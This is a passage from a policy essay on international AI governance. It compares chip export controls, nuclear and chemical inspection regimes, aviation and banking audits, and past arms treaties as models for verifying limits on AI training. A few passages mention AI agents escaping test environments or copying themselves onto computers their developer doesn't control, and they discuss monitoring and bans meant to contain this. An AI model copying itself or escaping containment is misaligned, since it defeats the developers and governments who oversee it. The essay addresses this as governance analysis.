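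The last step is sharing refusals, which requires more detail for chips than for nuclear equipment. A buyer who wants 40,000 chips could order 8,000 through each of five companies in five countries, and each licensing officer would see only a medium-sized order from a local firm. If one country refuses and its notice names only the local firm, the other four will learn nothing useful. The notice therefore has to name the suspected owner and the destination, and members have to add up the orders linked to each owner. Cloud companies would need a similar system for rejected customers, but they will be reluctant to share names with competitors, so the notices should probably go between governments.

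### Chip controls and Pax Silica in 2026

The closest thing to an AI supplier group is an understanding on chipmaking equipment. In 2023, under American pressure, Japan and the Netherlands introduced controls that overlapped with those of the United States, but the three governments published no common text. That arrangement is now strained by the MATCH Act, a bill proposed by American lawmakers from both parties that could further restrict ASML's exports to China. The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November 2026 and prefers voluntary controls agreed by several countries, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). People's Daily Online is a Chinese state outlet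 with an interest in publicising the dispute, but the Dutch objection is real. A supplier group relies on its members coordinating their controls, and a law that restricts an ally's exports replaces that coordination.

Washington has also made exceptions of its own. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. Allies whose companies had given up sales to China could fairly question the purpose of doing so.

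The same week, the United States launched Pax Silica, an initiative on the supply chains behind AI. Seven countries signed its declaration on 12 December 2025. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the American think tank ITIF, lists 25 signatories by August 2026. The European Commission signed for the EU in June. Taiwan has endorsed the principles in a separate statement but is not a signatory, according to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica*.

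Pax Silica is wider than a supplier group and much less demanding. The text published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources covers shared efforts on investment security, infrastructure and "cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies". It has no control list, no exchange of refusals and no rule against undercutting.

In November 2026 ten participants went a little further with the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprinted. They defined sensitive technologies as those whose theft or transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage, or would otherwise put the participants' security at significant risk. They also proposed five working groups, including one on supply chains and one on security. The shared definition could lead to a shared list of such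 technologies. But neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan is among the ten, so a list the ten drew up alone would not cover the main makers of advanced lithography machines and advanced chips.

### Whether a group aimed at China rules out an agreement with it

The main objection is that a group designed to deny China chips can't be an agreement with China, and may make one harder to reach. China has responded to American controls with its own controls on gallium and germanium in 2023 and wider ones on rare earths in 2025. It has also started a rival organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026.

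A draft letter from the US State Department would force partners to choose between the two, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*, which relied on Reuters. The draft warned that Pax Silica can't be combined with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both. Reuters could not establish when Washington would send the letter or whether the text might change first. A Chinese trade scholar in Global Times' *US AI take‑sides draft fuels tech split, a futile geopolitical gamble* called the plan "geopolitical containment". Chinese officials will probably suspect the same motive in AI safety negotiations.

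Defenders of supplier controls reply that such controls have often preceded or supported wider agreements. The best example is the NSG's 1992 rule on inspections, which the members of the NPT endorsed at their 1995 conference. A condition that a few dozen exporters had set for their customers thus became the policy of nearly every country. The Australia Group likewise formed eight years before states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, though it is hard to show that the group did much to bring about the treaty.

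These examples support the controls less than they seem to, because the nuclear groups were formed after the NPT and helped to carry it out. More importantly, both superpowers were suppliers. When the Soviet Union and the United States met in London in 1975, both wanted to keep the bomb from third countries, and neither was trying to deny the other anything.

The closer parallel to today's chip controls is CoCom, the Western embargo on strategic goods for the Soviet bloc, which lasted from 1949 to 1994. It did not prevent agreement, since the United States and the Soviet Union concluded deals from the hotline to START I while it was in force. But it did not grow into an agreement either. Russia joined its successor only after the Cold War had ended, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement* by NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks. Agreement on AI may also be harder. The Soviet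 Union built its missiles without Western parts, so the embargo and the missile treaties concerned different things, whereas a cap on AI training would have to count chips, which Washington also withholds from China.

A supplier group would be easier to reconcile with an agreement if exporters set a condition that a Chinese buyer could meet, such as the register of training runs, and sold more chips to data centres that accepted it. American officials who want to preserve a lead would object that nobody can take the chips back if the buyer later abandons the register, and would probably insist on small shipments at first.

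The United States and China could form a second, much narrower group on the London model to keep the most dangerous AI tools from everyone else. Neither country gains if a terrorist group obtains a model that can guide it through making a virus. They could agree that their companies will not publish or export the weights of any model that tests show can give such guidance, and tell each other about suspicious requests. The group would have to include China because Chinese companies publish capable models for anyone to download. Those companies would lose some of their reach abroad, and Beijing would want to know that American companies were following the same rule.

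## Choosing between a standard-setting body and an inspection agency

If exporters sell chips on condition that the buyer keeps a register of its training runs, someone has to decide what the register must contain and someone has to check it. Governments could give this work to an international body, which might write rules, audit the national regulators who apply them, or inspect facilities itself. States concede the least to a body that only writes rules and the most to one that can inspect their facilities. Most existing bodies have more than one of these powers.

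| Body | Writes rules? | Audits national regulators? | Enters facilities? | What can follow a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, on weapons | Yes, in agreements with each state | Checks each state's nuclear accounts | Yes | A report to the UN Security Council |
| IAEA, on safety | Yes, but they are non-binding | By invitation | By invitation | Advice |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Applies those in its treaty | Checks each state's declarations | Yes | Loss of rights, or a report to the UN |
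| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Yes, but states can declare that they differ | Yes | Only as part of an audit | Other countries may restrict the state's airlines |
| Basel Committee on Banking Supervision | Yes, but they are non-binding | Reviews its members' rules | No | A published bad grade |

### How the IAEA gained its powers

President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953, and governments founded it in 1957 to help countries use nuclear energy and to check that they did not use that help to make weapons. At first its inspectors could inspect only the reactors and fuel that a state had agreed to submit, often because the seller insisted. From the early 1970s, the NPT required every member without nuclear weapons to declare all its nuclear material and open it to inspection, which is called full-scope inspection.

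Under full-scope inspection, inspectors still mostly checked what a state had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had run part of its secret programme at a site they had been visiting regularly. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information, access to more places at short notice, and the right to take environmental samples that can reveal traces of undeclared work. States can choose whether to accept it. According to the EU, by June 2026 the IAEA had concluded that all the nuclear material of 75 states was in peaceful use, and was still evaluating 63 other states that had accepted the protocol.

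Inspectors spend much of their time on accounts. For each plant they calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The difference between a plant's recorded and measured plutonium should be close to zero, but nobody can measure every gram. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements are accurate to 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, ten times what the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors at such plants therefore also rely on cameras, seals and a constant presence. Counting chip-hours at a very large data centre would raise the same difficulty.

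According to the IAEA, the agency applied these checks in 190 states in 2024, carrying out more than 3,000 inspections and other field activities at over 1,300 sites. Nuclear Engineering International reported a similar number of activities in 2023, when inspectors spent over 14,000 days at the sites, or less than five days per activity. The regular budget for the work was about €150 million a year in the early 2020s. The IAEA employs around 2,500 people, a few hundred of them inspectors.

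Countries with very little nuclear material can suspend most of their inspection duties. The IAEA tightened this exemption in 2005, but some countries have kept the old version, and the IAEA says it can no longer draw a conclusion about them. An AI agency would face the same problem if it exempted countries with few chips and one of them later built a large data centre.

### What inspectors have found

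The IAEA is better at watching declared sites than at finding secret ones. Iraq's programme was exposed only because of a war. Wasil and colleagues describe how an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, after which inspectors confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. The best case in the agency's favour is North Korea, where its samples showed in 1992 that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. When the IAEA asked to inspect two more sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT.

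The International Atomic Energy Agency can't punish anyone. Its board reports breaches to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions on Iran after such a report. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and wider inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left that deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and Iran gradually stopped complying.

Inspectors also depend on the host's continued consent. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iranian officials accused the IAEA of paving the way for the attacks, and the agency lost access to the damaged sites. According to the IAEA (2026), it stopped all field work in Iran in February 2026 because of renewed fighting, and by June had resumed it only at the Bushehr power station. The agency could not reach a conclusion for 2025 about material it had been unable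 to check, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to a statement published by the UK government (2026). Earlier inspections had at least given other governments a record of how much uranium to look for.

### The OPCW and its unused power

The OPCW, with about 500 staff, checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Most of its industry inspections are routine visits to plants it selects from those that states have declared as handling certain chemicals. The OPCW (2025) approved 210 of these inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. Its 2026 budget is €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification. The 2027 inspection total would restore the pre-pandemic level, as India had requested in its *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), while welcoming a budget with no growth. Thirty-two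 members were behind with their payments. With roughly 5,000 declared plants, 210 visits a year would reach the average plant about once every 24 years, though inspectors visit the riskier ones more often.

The convention also provides for challenge inspections, in which any member can ask the OPCW to inspect a suspicious site anywhere in another member's territory. The inspectors can arrive 12 hours after giving notice, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's council can stop the inspection, but only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours.

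No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that requested one might have to reveal how its spies knew about the site, and the accused state could demand an inspection in return. An inspection that found nothing would also make the accused state look innocent. That state can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site, and it can cover sensitive equipment. An American law of 1998 further weakens the right to inspect by letting the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds.

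The power might still deter some cheating, but nobody can measure that. Instead of using it, the OPCW sent special missions to investigate chemical attacks in Syria, and in 2021 its members suspended some of Syria's rights. Russia protected Syria from stronger action in the Security Council. When the United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, the OPCW considered the evidence "insufficiently substantiated" and opened no inspection, according to Wasil and colleagues.

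An agreement on AI would be more likely to lead to inspections if nobody had to make an accusation first. Washington and Beijing could fix a yearly number of visits and choose the data centres by lottery, so that a visit would not imply that either government suspected the other.

### Auditing the regulators instead

ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, leaves the regulation of airlines and aircraft to national authorities and checks whether those authorities are competent. It writes standards on matters such as pilot licences, maintenance and air traffic control, and a state that does not meet a standard must say so. Since 1999, ICAO has audited each state's aviation authority, looking at the state's aviation laws, the training of its inspectors and whether the authority makes airlines fix the problems inspectors find.

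ICAO can't ground an airline, but its findings can cost airlines money. Under the 1944 treaty that created it, a country has to accept another's certificates only if the rules behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's. In June 2015 ICAO publicly flagged serious weaknesses in Thailand's oversight. Japan and South Korea had already restricted new Thai flights, and in December the United States lowered its rating of Thailand, which barred Thai airlines from adding American routes. Thailand reorganised its regulator and recertified its airlines, and ICAO removed the flag in 2017. The United States did not restore its rating until 2025.

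The Basel Committee has even less formal power. Central banks of rich countries created it in 1974 after a German bank failed and left foreign banks with losses. Its standards, such as how much capital a bank must hold against its loans, have no legal force until governments put them into national law. Before the first capital standard in 1988, the United States and Britain had agreed on one between themselves. They threatened to apply it to foreign banks in their markets, which gave Japan and others a strong reason to join. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the 1988 standard.

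Grades alone have worked less well. In 2014 the committee's reviewers judged the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", but the EU kept several of the exceptions they had criticised. The committee's members also agreed to apply its latest reforms by January 2023, but the United States and the EU missed the date. A large market can ignore the committee, whereas Thailand had to respond to ICAO's finding once other countries had acted on it.

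An audit can also find a regulator competent and miss a dangerous product. The United States had done well in ICAO's audits before two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killed 346 people. The American regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's employees. China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did.

The IAEA shows that one body can both set standards and carry out inspections. Besides inspecting for weapons, it publishes standards on reactor safety and sends experts to review a plant or a regulator if the government invites them. The safety standards don't bind its members, except when they receive the IAEA's own help. Governments have accepted inspectors to reassure their neighbours about bombs, but most insist that reactor safety is their own responsibility. Oversight of AI might be divided in a similar way,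 with inspections for secret training runs and voluntary standards for ordinary products.

### Why tankers obeyed one rule and ignored another

The best evidence on what kind of rule works comes from oil tankers. Until the 1950s, crews washed out their tanks with sea water after a delivery, filled some of them with more sea water as ballast, and dumped the oily water before reaching port. About 0.4% of the cargo stuck to the tanks, which was 400 tons on an average voyage. Tankers dumped a million tons or more a year, about twice as much as they spilled in accidents, according to Mitchell (1995), *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*.

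An international convention, known as MARPOL, tackled this with two kinds of rule that applied to the same countries over the same years.

| | Discharge limits | Equipment rules |
|---|---|---|
| What they required | No visible oil within 50 miles of a coast, at most 60 litres per mile elsewhere, and at most 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity per voyage | Separate ballast tanks, or a system for washing tanks with crude oil instead of water. Large tankers built after 1982 needed both |
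| Cost to the owner | Careful crews could save $17,000 of oil a voyage | $5 million a ship for separate tanks, plus $1,500 a voyage |
| Who could notice a breach | Aircraft and ships that happened to see it, or inspectors in oil-exporting ports | Anyone who built or inspected the ship |
| Punishment | Prosecution, often only by the ship's own flag state | Prosecution, or detention in port |
| Industry's view | Oil companies proposed and supported them | Most shipping states opposed them |

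On a 100,000-ton tanker, the cargo limit allowed less than seven of the 400 tons of oil to go into the sea. If captains had obeyed it, the limit would have ended nearly all the pollution at little cost. The equipment rules were far more expensive, and governments adopted them largely to head off an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more. Yet Mitchell found in *Regime design matters* (1994) that owners obeyed the equipment rules at "dramatically higher" rates.

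Mitchell gives four reasons. Separate tanks are easy to see, whereas an inspector who suspects dumping has to catch a ship at sea or ask why its tanks are so clean on arrival. Keeping a ship in port costs its owner money immediately, so the threat was credible. Governments had little new work, because inspectors already visited ships and private societies already certified them. Most importantly, the rule prevented violations. A captain could dump oil alone at night, but an owner who wanted a ship without the equipment would have had to persuade a shipyard to build it, a society to certify it and an insurer to cover it, all against the rules.

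The savings did little to increase compliance with the discharge limits because they often went to someone other than the shipowner. Oil companies owned the cargo, while independent owners ran many of the ships and had little reason to save a customer's leftover oil. Support from powerful companies may therefore not be enough to make a rule work. The oil companies sincerely preferred the discharge limits, but many of the people who had to carry them out worked for others.

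The comparison is unusually good because it covers the same countries over the same period. But it is easier to count the ships that have washing systems than to check that crews use them properly. Mitchell (1994), in *Heterogeneities at Two Levels*, adds that success depended on differences among states and companies that the rules could exploit. Some states cared enough about pollution to detain ships, and the ships had to enter those states' ports.

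The history of oil tanker regulation suggests that an AI agreement should regulate equipment where it can. A rule against training a model above a certain size is like a limit on oil discharges, because a company can break it in private. An equipment rule would require every large data centre to be built with sealed meters that record how long its chips run together, and would forbid chipmakers to deliver to a site without them. To cheat, the buyer would then need help from both a chipmaker and a construction company. TSMC and a few others make nearly all the most advanced chips, so there would be even fewer manufacturers to watch than there were shipyards.

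But unlike ships, data centres don't enter foreign ports, where officials could detain them. A Chinese company using Chinese chips in a Chinese building would deal only with firms that answer to Beijing. Owners could also tamper with a meter more easily than they could remove a ballast tank. The equipment rule would work best for exported chips, and would still need some foreign inspectors for domestic ones.

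### Proposals for an AI organisation

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. The agency would inspect the most capable projects, require audits and restrict how companies deployed their systems. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the idea the next month. The usual objections to nuclear comparisons apply to this proposal, and with AI, states are also less sure what the dangerous material is. Nuclear inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as significant, but there is no agreed figure for a dangerous amount of computing.

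Supporters of an inspection agency have copied the IAEA's bargain as well as its inspections. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", one of the works in Hatz's review, would have member states regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI with others and limit non-members' access to chips. Emery-Xu and colleagues go further by reviving the idea behind the Baruch Plan. They accept that states would have to give up a great deal of sovereignty. Few governments would consider doing so now.

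In 2023, Robert Trager and his co-authors proposed a body closer to ICAO. Their International AI Organization would set minimum standards for civilian AI and certify states whose laws and regulators met them, so international officials would not need to inspect companies. Certified states would refuse to import goods that depend on AI from uncertified countries and would stop exporting advanced chips to them. This threat could work on a middle-sized economy such as Thailand's. It would work less well between the United States and China, which have little AI trade left to lose because Washington already restricts chip exports to China and American chatbots are unavailable there.

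The proposal also assumes that each state has a regulator to audit. China requires companies to register public chatbots with a government office. The United States relies on a voluntary accord and a few state laws to govern its frontier companies, so an auditor in Washington would find little to inspect. A government without a domestic regulator would have to create one before it could use the ICAO model.

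China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 as a way to help poorer countries share in AI and to bring countries' rules and technical standards closer together. The proposal included no right to inspect anyone, which makes the organization a standards and development body. If its members write standards without the United States while American-led groups write others, companies could face two sets of standards, and governments would have no shared standard to check compliance against.

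The United States and China both take part in one standards body, a joint AI committee that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its partner for electrical standards set up in 2017. The American standards institute runs its secretariat, and its first chair worked for the Chinese company Huawei. In December 2023 it published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation should manage AI. A company can hire a private auditor to certify that it assesses risks, assigns responsibility and reviews problems. The standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, so a certified company could still train a model that helps people make weapons.

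### What an inspector and a standard would cover

For AI, standards and inspections would deal with the same problems at different points.

| Problem | What a standard would specify | What an auditor would ask the national regulator | What an inspector would examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large training runs | How to measure computing power and what the register must record | Who has registered, and when the regulator last checked | Chips, power records and a sample of registered jobs |
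| Theft of model weights | Who may reach them and how to store them | Whether the regulator has tested companies' defences | Access logs, locks and the results of attempted break-ins |
| Dangerous abilities | Which tests to run and what result requires safeguards | Whether its staff could repeat the tests | Test records, or the model itself on a machine both sides trust |
| Escaped agents | How to isolate test systems and watch them | What it did about reported escapes | Network connections and monitoring records |

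The sample of registered jobs does not need to be large. IAEA inspectors use a formula to decide how many containers to open, and it would work for a data centre too:

*n* = *N* × (1 − *β*^(1/*d*))

Here *N* is the number of jobs in the register, *d* is the number that are false, *β* is the chance that inspectors miss all of the false ones, and *n* is the number of jobs they need to check. Suppose a register lists 10,000 jobs and the operator has disguised a forbidden training run as 100 of them. To have a 90% chance of picking at least one (*β* = 0.1), inspectors need to check 228 jobs. If the operator splits the run into only ten jobs, they need to check 2,057. But ten jobs big enough to hold the run would stand out, so inspectors could check the largest jobs first. The formula assumes that inspectors recognise a false job when they check it. This usually means rerunning the job, which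 would require access to the operator's code.

### The cost to secrets

The main objection to inspectors is that a rival who repeats a training job learns how it works. Chemical companies had a similar worry, and the OPCW's rules let a plant shroud its equipment and negotiate what inspectors may see. An AI company could run the check on an isolated machine and show inspectors only whether the result matched. States can also refuse particular inspectors, although Iran used this right in 2023 to exclude some of the IAEA's most experienced ones.

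In 2001 the United States rejected an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly out of concern for companies' proprietary information. It also argued that the measures would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts". A government could object to AI inspections on both grounds, since inspectors who saw enough to catch a small hidden training run would also see a great deal of ordinary business.

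Having no inspectors also had serious consequences. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme employed over 50,000 people, and the West learned of its scale only when two of the programme's scientists defected. Wasil and colleagues conclude from the Biological Weapons Convention and four other agreements that an AI agreement will need strong verification. Five agreements are too few to establish this firmly. Inspectors might also have missed the Soviet laboratories, as they missed Iraq's, but the convention gave nobody the right to look for them.

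Wasil and colleagues also suggest reserving seats on an AI agency's governing body for leading AI powers, which would help to persuade the United States and China to join. The IAEA's board keeps 13 of its 35 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the OPCW reserves some council seats for countries with large chemical industries. Reserved seats would not solve the problem of enforcement, because the United States and China are permanent members of the Security Council and could veto any action against themselves.

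For this reason two rivals may prefer to inspect each other. Under START I, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases, and stood permanently at the gates of certain factories to check any vehicle big enough to hold a missile. The two governments settled disputes in a confidential commission that worked by consensus. No agency had to judge them, and each could respond to a breach itself. But the inspectors had to come from the two governments' own armed forces and civil services, so other countries, such as Britain, India or Brazil, would have to trust them that both sides were complying.

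An international agency would also have trouble hiring. American officials warned in 1946 that good people would not want a job with only "a negative and policing function". Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest that an AI agency should also have a positive purpose, perhaps safety research. It would still compete for staff with companies that pay far more than governments do.

### Standards that arrive late or suit their authors

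Standard-setters rarely threaten anyone's secrets, but they tend to be slow. In May 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the technical standards that companies would use to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The bodies missed their April 2025 deadline, which was one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. Companies released several generations of models in the meantime. A standard can last longer if it describes an aim, such as "no agent may reach an outside network during a test", and lets the method be updated, though an aim is harder to check than a method.

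Firms also write many of the standards that bind them, because they employ most of the people who understand the subject. The Basel Committee's second set of capital rules, agreed in 2004, let large banks use their own models to calculate how risky their loans were. Banks had lobbied for this, since a bank that estimated less risk could hold less capital. Many banks entered the 2008 financial crisis with too little capital, and the committee later limited how far the models could lower the amount required. An AI standard that let each developer choose its own tests for dangerous abilities would give developers the same opportunity to understate risk. Governments could limit that opportunity by paying independent experts to attend the standard-setting meetings and by choosing the tests themselves.

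Some problems don't need inspectors. If both governments want to keep AI agents inside their test environments, a company that follows a shared standard protects itself as well as others, and neither government gains much by cheating, so a standard with audits of the regulators would probably be enough. A limit on training runs is different because a government could gain a large advantage by cheating in secret, and with only a standard, neither side could be sure the other was complying.

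Governments that aren't ready to admit inspectors could start by agreeing on a standard for monitoring equipment. American and Chinese engineers, for example, could specify a sealed meter, and each government could require it in new data centres above a certain size. Installing the meters would reveal nothing to the other country, because each would keep its own records until the two governments agreed on who could read them. The meters would probably cost very little compared with the chips they measured. If the governments later agreed on a cap, inspectors could start from these records instead of reconstructing years of work from company files.

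## Deciding when a ban or a cap is worth attempting

Inspectors and sealed meters would let two governments check a limit on AI training, but that doesn't settle whether to propose one. On the earlier scores, a cap rates 0 today, and a ban would rate 0 even if compliance were visible. Those scores do not count what the world might lose if nobody tries for either.

### The case for asking for a lot

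The case for attempting a ban or a cap starts from harm that could not be repaired. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies a halt, since governments impose strict rules on nuclear plants to prevent much smaller risks. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The 10% figure summarises expert opinion, which varies widely. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, so most put it lower. But a government that put the chance of extinction at 1% could still want a halt.

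Competition also stops companies from slowing down alone. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to support international work on the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint limit would remove much of the reason to race, which a hotline or a duty to report accidents would not do.

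Delay also makes a limit harder to enforce. Chips spread to more owners, and governments may start to build secret data centres. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors have to control how people use it as well as how companies train the next one. This is the most persuasive part of the case because it does not depend on the chance of extinction, though it assumes that a limit could work today.

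### Four questions for a drafter

Four questions help to show whether a ban or cap could work. Is the rule clear enough that an official can tell what is allowed without guessing at anyone's purpose? Can others detect a breach in time to respond? Do the parties place little value on what they would give up? What would happen after a breach?

Others see a breach in time if:

time to notice + time to respond < time the cheat needs

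A cap on AI training needs almost continuous monitoring and a response that the parties have agreed on in advance, because a forbidden training run might take only three months. An inspector who came every six months could arrive after it had ended, when the company could have hidden copies of the model anywhere. By contrast, a battleship took about three years to build in the 1920s, so a government whose naval attaché noticed a secret one after a year had two years to respond.

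The table puts the questions to five older agreements.

| Agreement | Bright line? | Breach seen in time? | Worth little to those who gave it up? | What followed a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Yes, in tons and gun sizes | Yes for battleships, no for a cruiser's exact weight | No | Rivals could build too |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Partly, since it depends on purpose | No | Yes for Washington, no for Moscow | Accusations |
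| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Mostly | Yes at declared sites | Yes for most armies | Syria lost some rights |
| Blinding laser ban, 1995 | Mostly | Yes, once someone used one | Yes | No confirmed use in battle |
| Landmine ban, 1997 | Yes | Yes, once someone laid them | Yes for members at peace | Condemnation |

### Germ weapons and gas

President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, so the United States had already done what the treaty required. His advisers thought the weapons added little to the American nuclear arsenal and that poorer countries could copy them cheaply. The treaty bans biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so whether a laboratory may legally grow anthrax depends on its purpose, and the treaty provided no inspectors to check.

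The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States accused the Soviet Union of a breach the next year, but it never took a formal complaint to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. President Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. According to Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who defected that year, many of his colleagues had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have corrected that belief, which is a reason to include them even if the complying side would learn nothing from them.

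The Chemical Weapons Convention had inspectors and a willing industry. American chemical companies helped work out the inspection rules and tested them in their own plants. In 1997 they lobbied the US Senate to ratify the treaty, partly because it restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that don't join. Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. Inspectors confirmed the destruction of the last of it in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline. Russia and the United States, which held most of it, both finished late, but other members accepted the delay because they could see the work going on.

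Syria is the convention's worst failure. It joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. Investigators later found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine again. The OPCW estimated in 2025, after the Assad government fell, that more than 100 suspected sites might remain. Inspection worked for what Syria declared, much as it did for Iraq's nuclear plants. The threat of force got Syria to join, but members could not agree on any comparable threat to stop it from cheating.

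Chemical weapons were also fairly easy to give up, because trained troops can protect themselves with masks and suits, and the wind can blow gas back onto the army that released it. Governments that want frontier AI see no such drawbacks in it.

### Battleship ratios

The naval treaty of 1922 is more relevant to AI because the ships were valuable. The parties set total battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, with about 1.75 each for France and Italy. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Japan was spending about a third of its government budget on the navy, so its leaders had reason to want to spend less. They accepted the smaller share in return for an American and British promise not to fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific.

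The parties cheated on the details. They had agreed that no cruiser would exceed 10,000 tons, but several Italian and Japanese ships were over the limit by a tenth or more. This was hard to detect because an attaché could count ships from the harbour but not weigh them. The Italian cruiser *Gorizia* had been in service for nearly five years when it went into a British dry dock at Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, and engineers there worked out that it was overweight.

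A 1930 treaty closed the largest gap by limiting cruisers, destroyers and submarines. By then Japanese officers increasingly saw the ratio as an insult, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave at the end of 1936. It soon began building battleships of about 64,000 tons. The limits had held for almost 15 years without inspectors, a better record than most arms control has. They failed when Japan, which had the smaller share, no longer thought the bargain was worth keeping.

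A cap on AI training would raise the same problem of how large each country's share should be. Equal limits would end the United States' lead, which Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their own plan. Unequal limits would require China to accept a smaller share, as Japan did. Washington might persuade Beijing to agree by relaxing its chip controls, as it persuaded Tokyo by leaving its Pacific bases unfortified, but that deal lasted only as long as Japan wanted it.

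### What stigma did to lasers and landmines

Public disgust at blinding lasers met little military resistance, because no military plan depended on blinding people and each army had its own pilots and tank crews to protect. In 1995 a Chinese state company was offering for sale a laser that could injure eyes two or three kilometres away, and the United States had several designs. Sweden had pressed for a ban for years, and the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch campaigned against the weapons. China, Russia and the United States all eventually joined the ban, which activists often cite as proof that public disgust can stop a weapon before armies use it.

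The landmine ban went ahead without the major powers. When talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which requires consensus, produced only weak rules in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to write a treaty elsewhere. They signed it 14 months later. Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade has almost ended. Recorded casualties fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013. Some non-members also changed their behaviour. The United States, for example, has hardly used such mines since 1991.

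The stigma against landmines weakened when governments felt threatened. Russia has laid mines across Ukraine since 2022, and in 2024 the United States sent mines to Ukraine, a member of the mine ban treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, announced in 2025 that they would leave the treaty. It probably saved many thousands of people from injury, but mostly where nobody expected a large war. A government that wants a limit on AI to hold during a confrontation between the United States and China can't rely on stigma.

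### Applying the questions to AI

| Proposal | Bright line? | Breach seen in time? | Worth little to those who give it up? | What would follow a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI that copies itself without permission | Fairly clear | Usually only by the developer | Yes | The developer tries to shut it down |
| Ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons | Fairly clear | No | Probably | Nothing agreed |
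| Ban on superintelligence | Not until someone has built it | No | No | Nothing agreed |
| Cap on computing power for training | Yes, but its effect drifts | Only with monitoring that doesn't exist yet | No | The other side resumes |
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | Yes for computing, no for research | As for the cap, plus interviews | No | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |
| Ban on autonomous weapons | Disputed | Rarely | No | Condemnation |

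In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, issued a Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, with strong enforcement. Governments are about to miss that deadline. The campaigners' examples include nuclear launch decisions, self-copying, mass surveillance and AI that poses as a human. Many governments value mass surveillance and would refuse to give it up, but none has an obvious use for a model that copies itself onto computers its developer doesn't control. Drafters would do better to negotiate the self-copying ban separately. It would also not need much verification, because developers have their own reasons to contain their models, although they might not want to admit that one had escaped.

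A second statement, from late 2025, asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and the public firmly supports it. Its signatories included five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. The demand is popular, but inspectors would find it hard to check compliance. Superintelligence describes what a system can do, so officials could confirm a breach only by testing a system that someone had already built.

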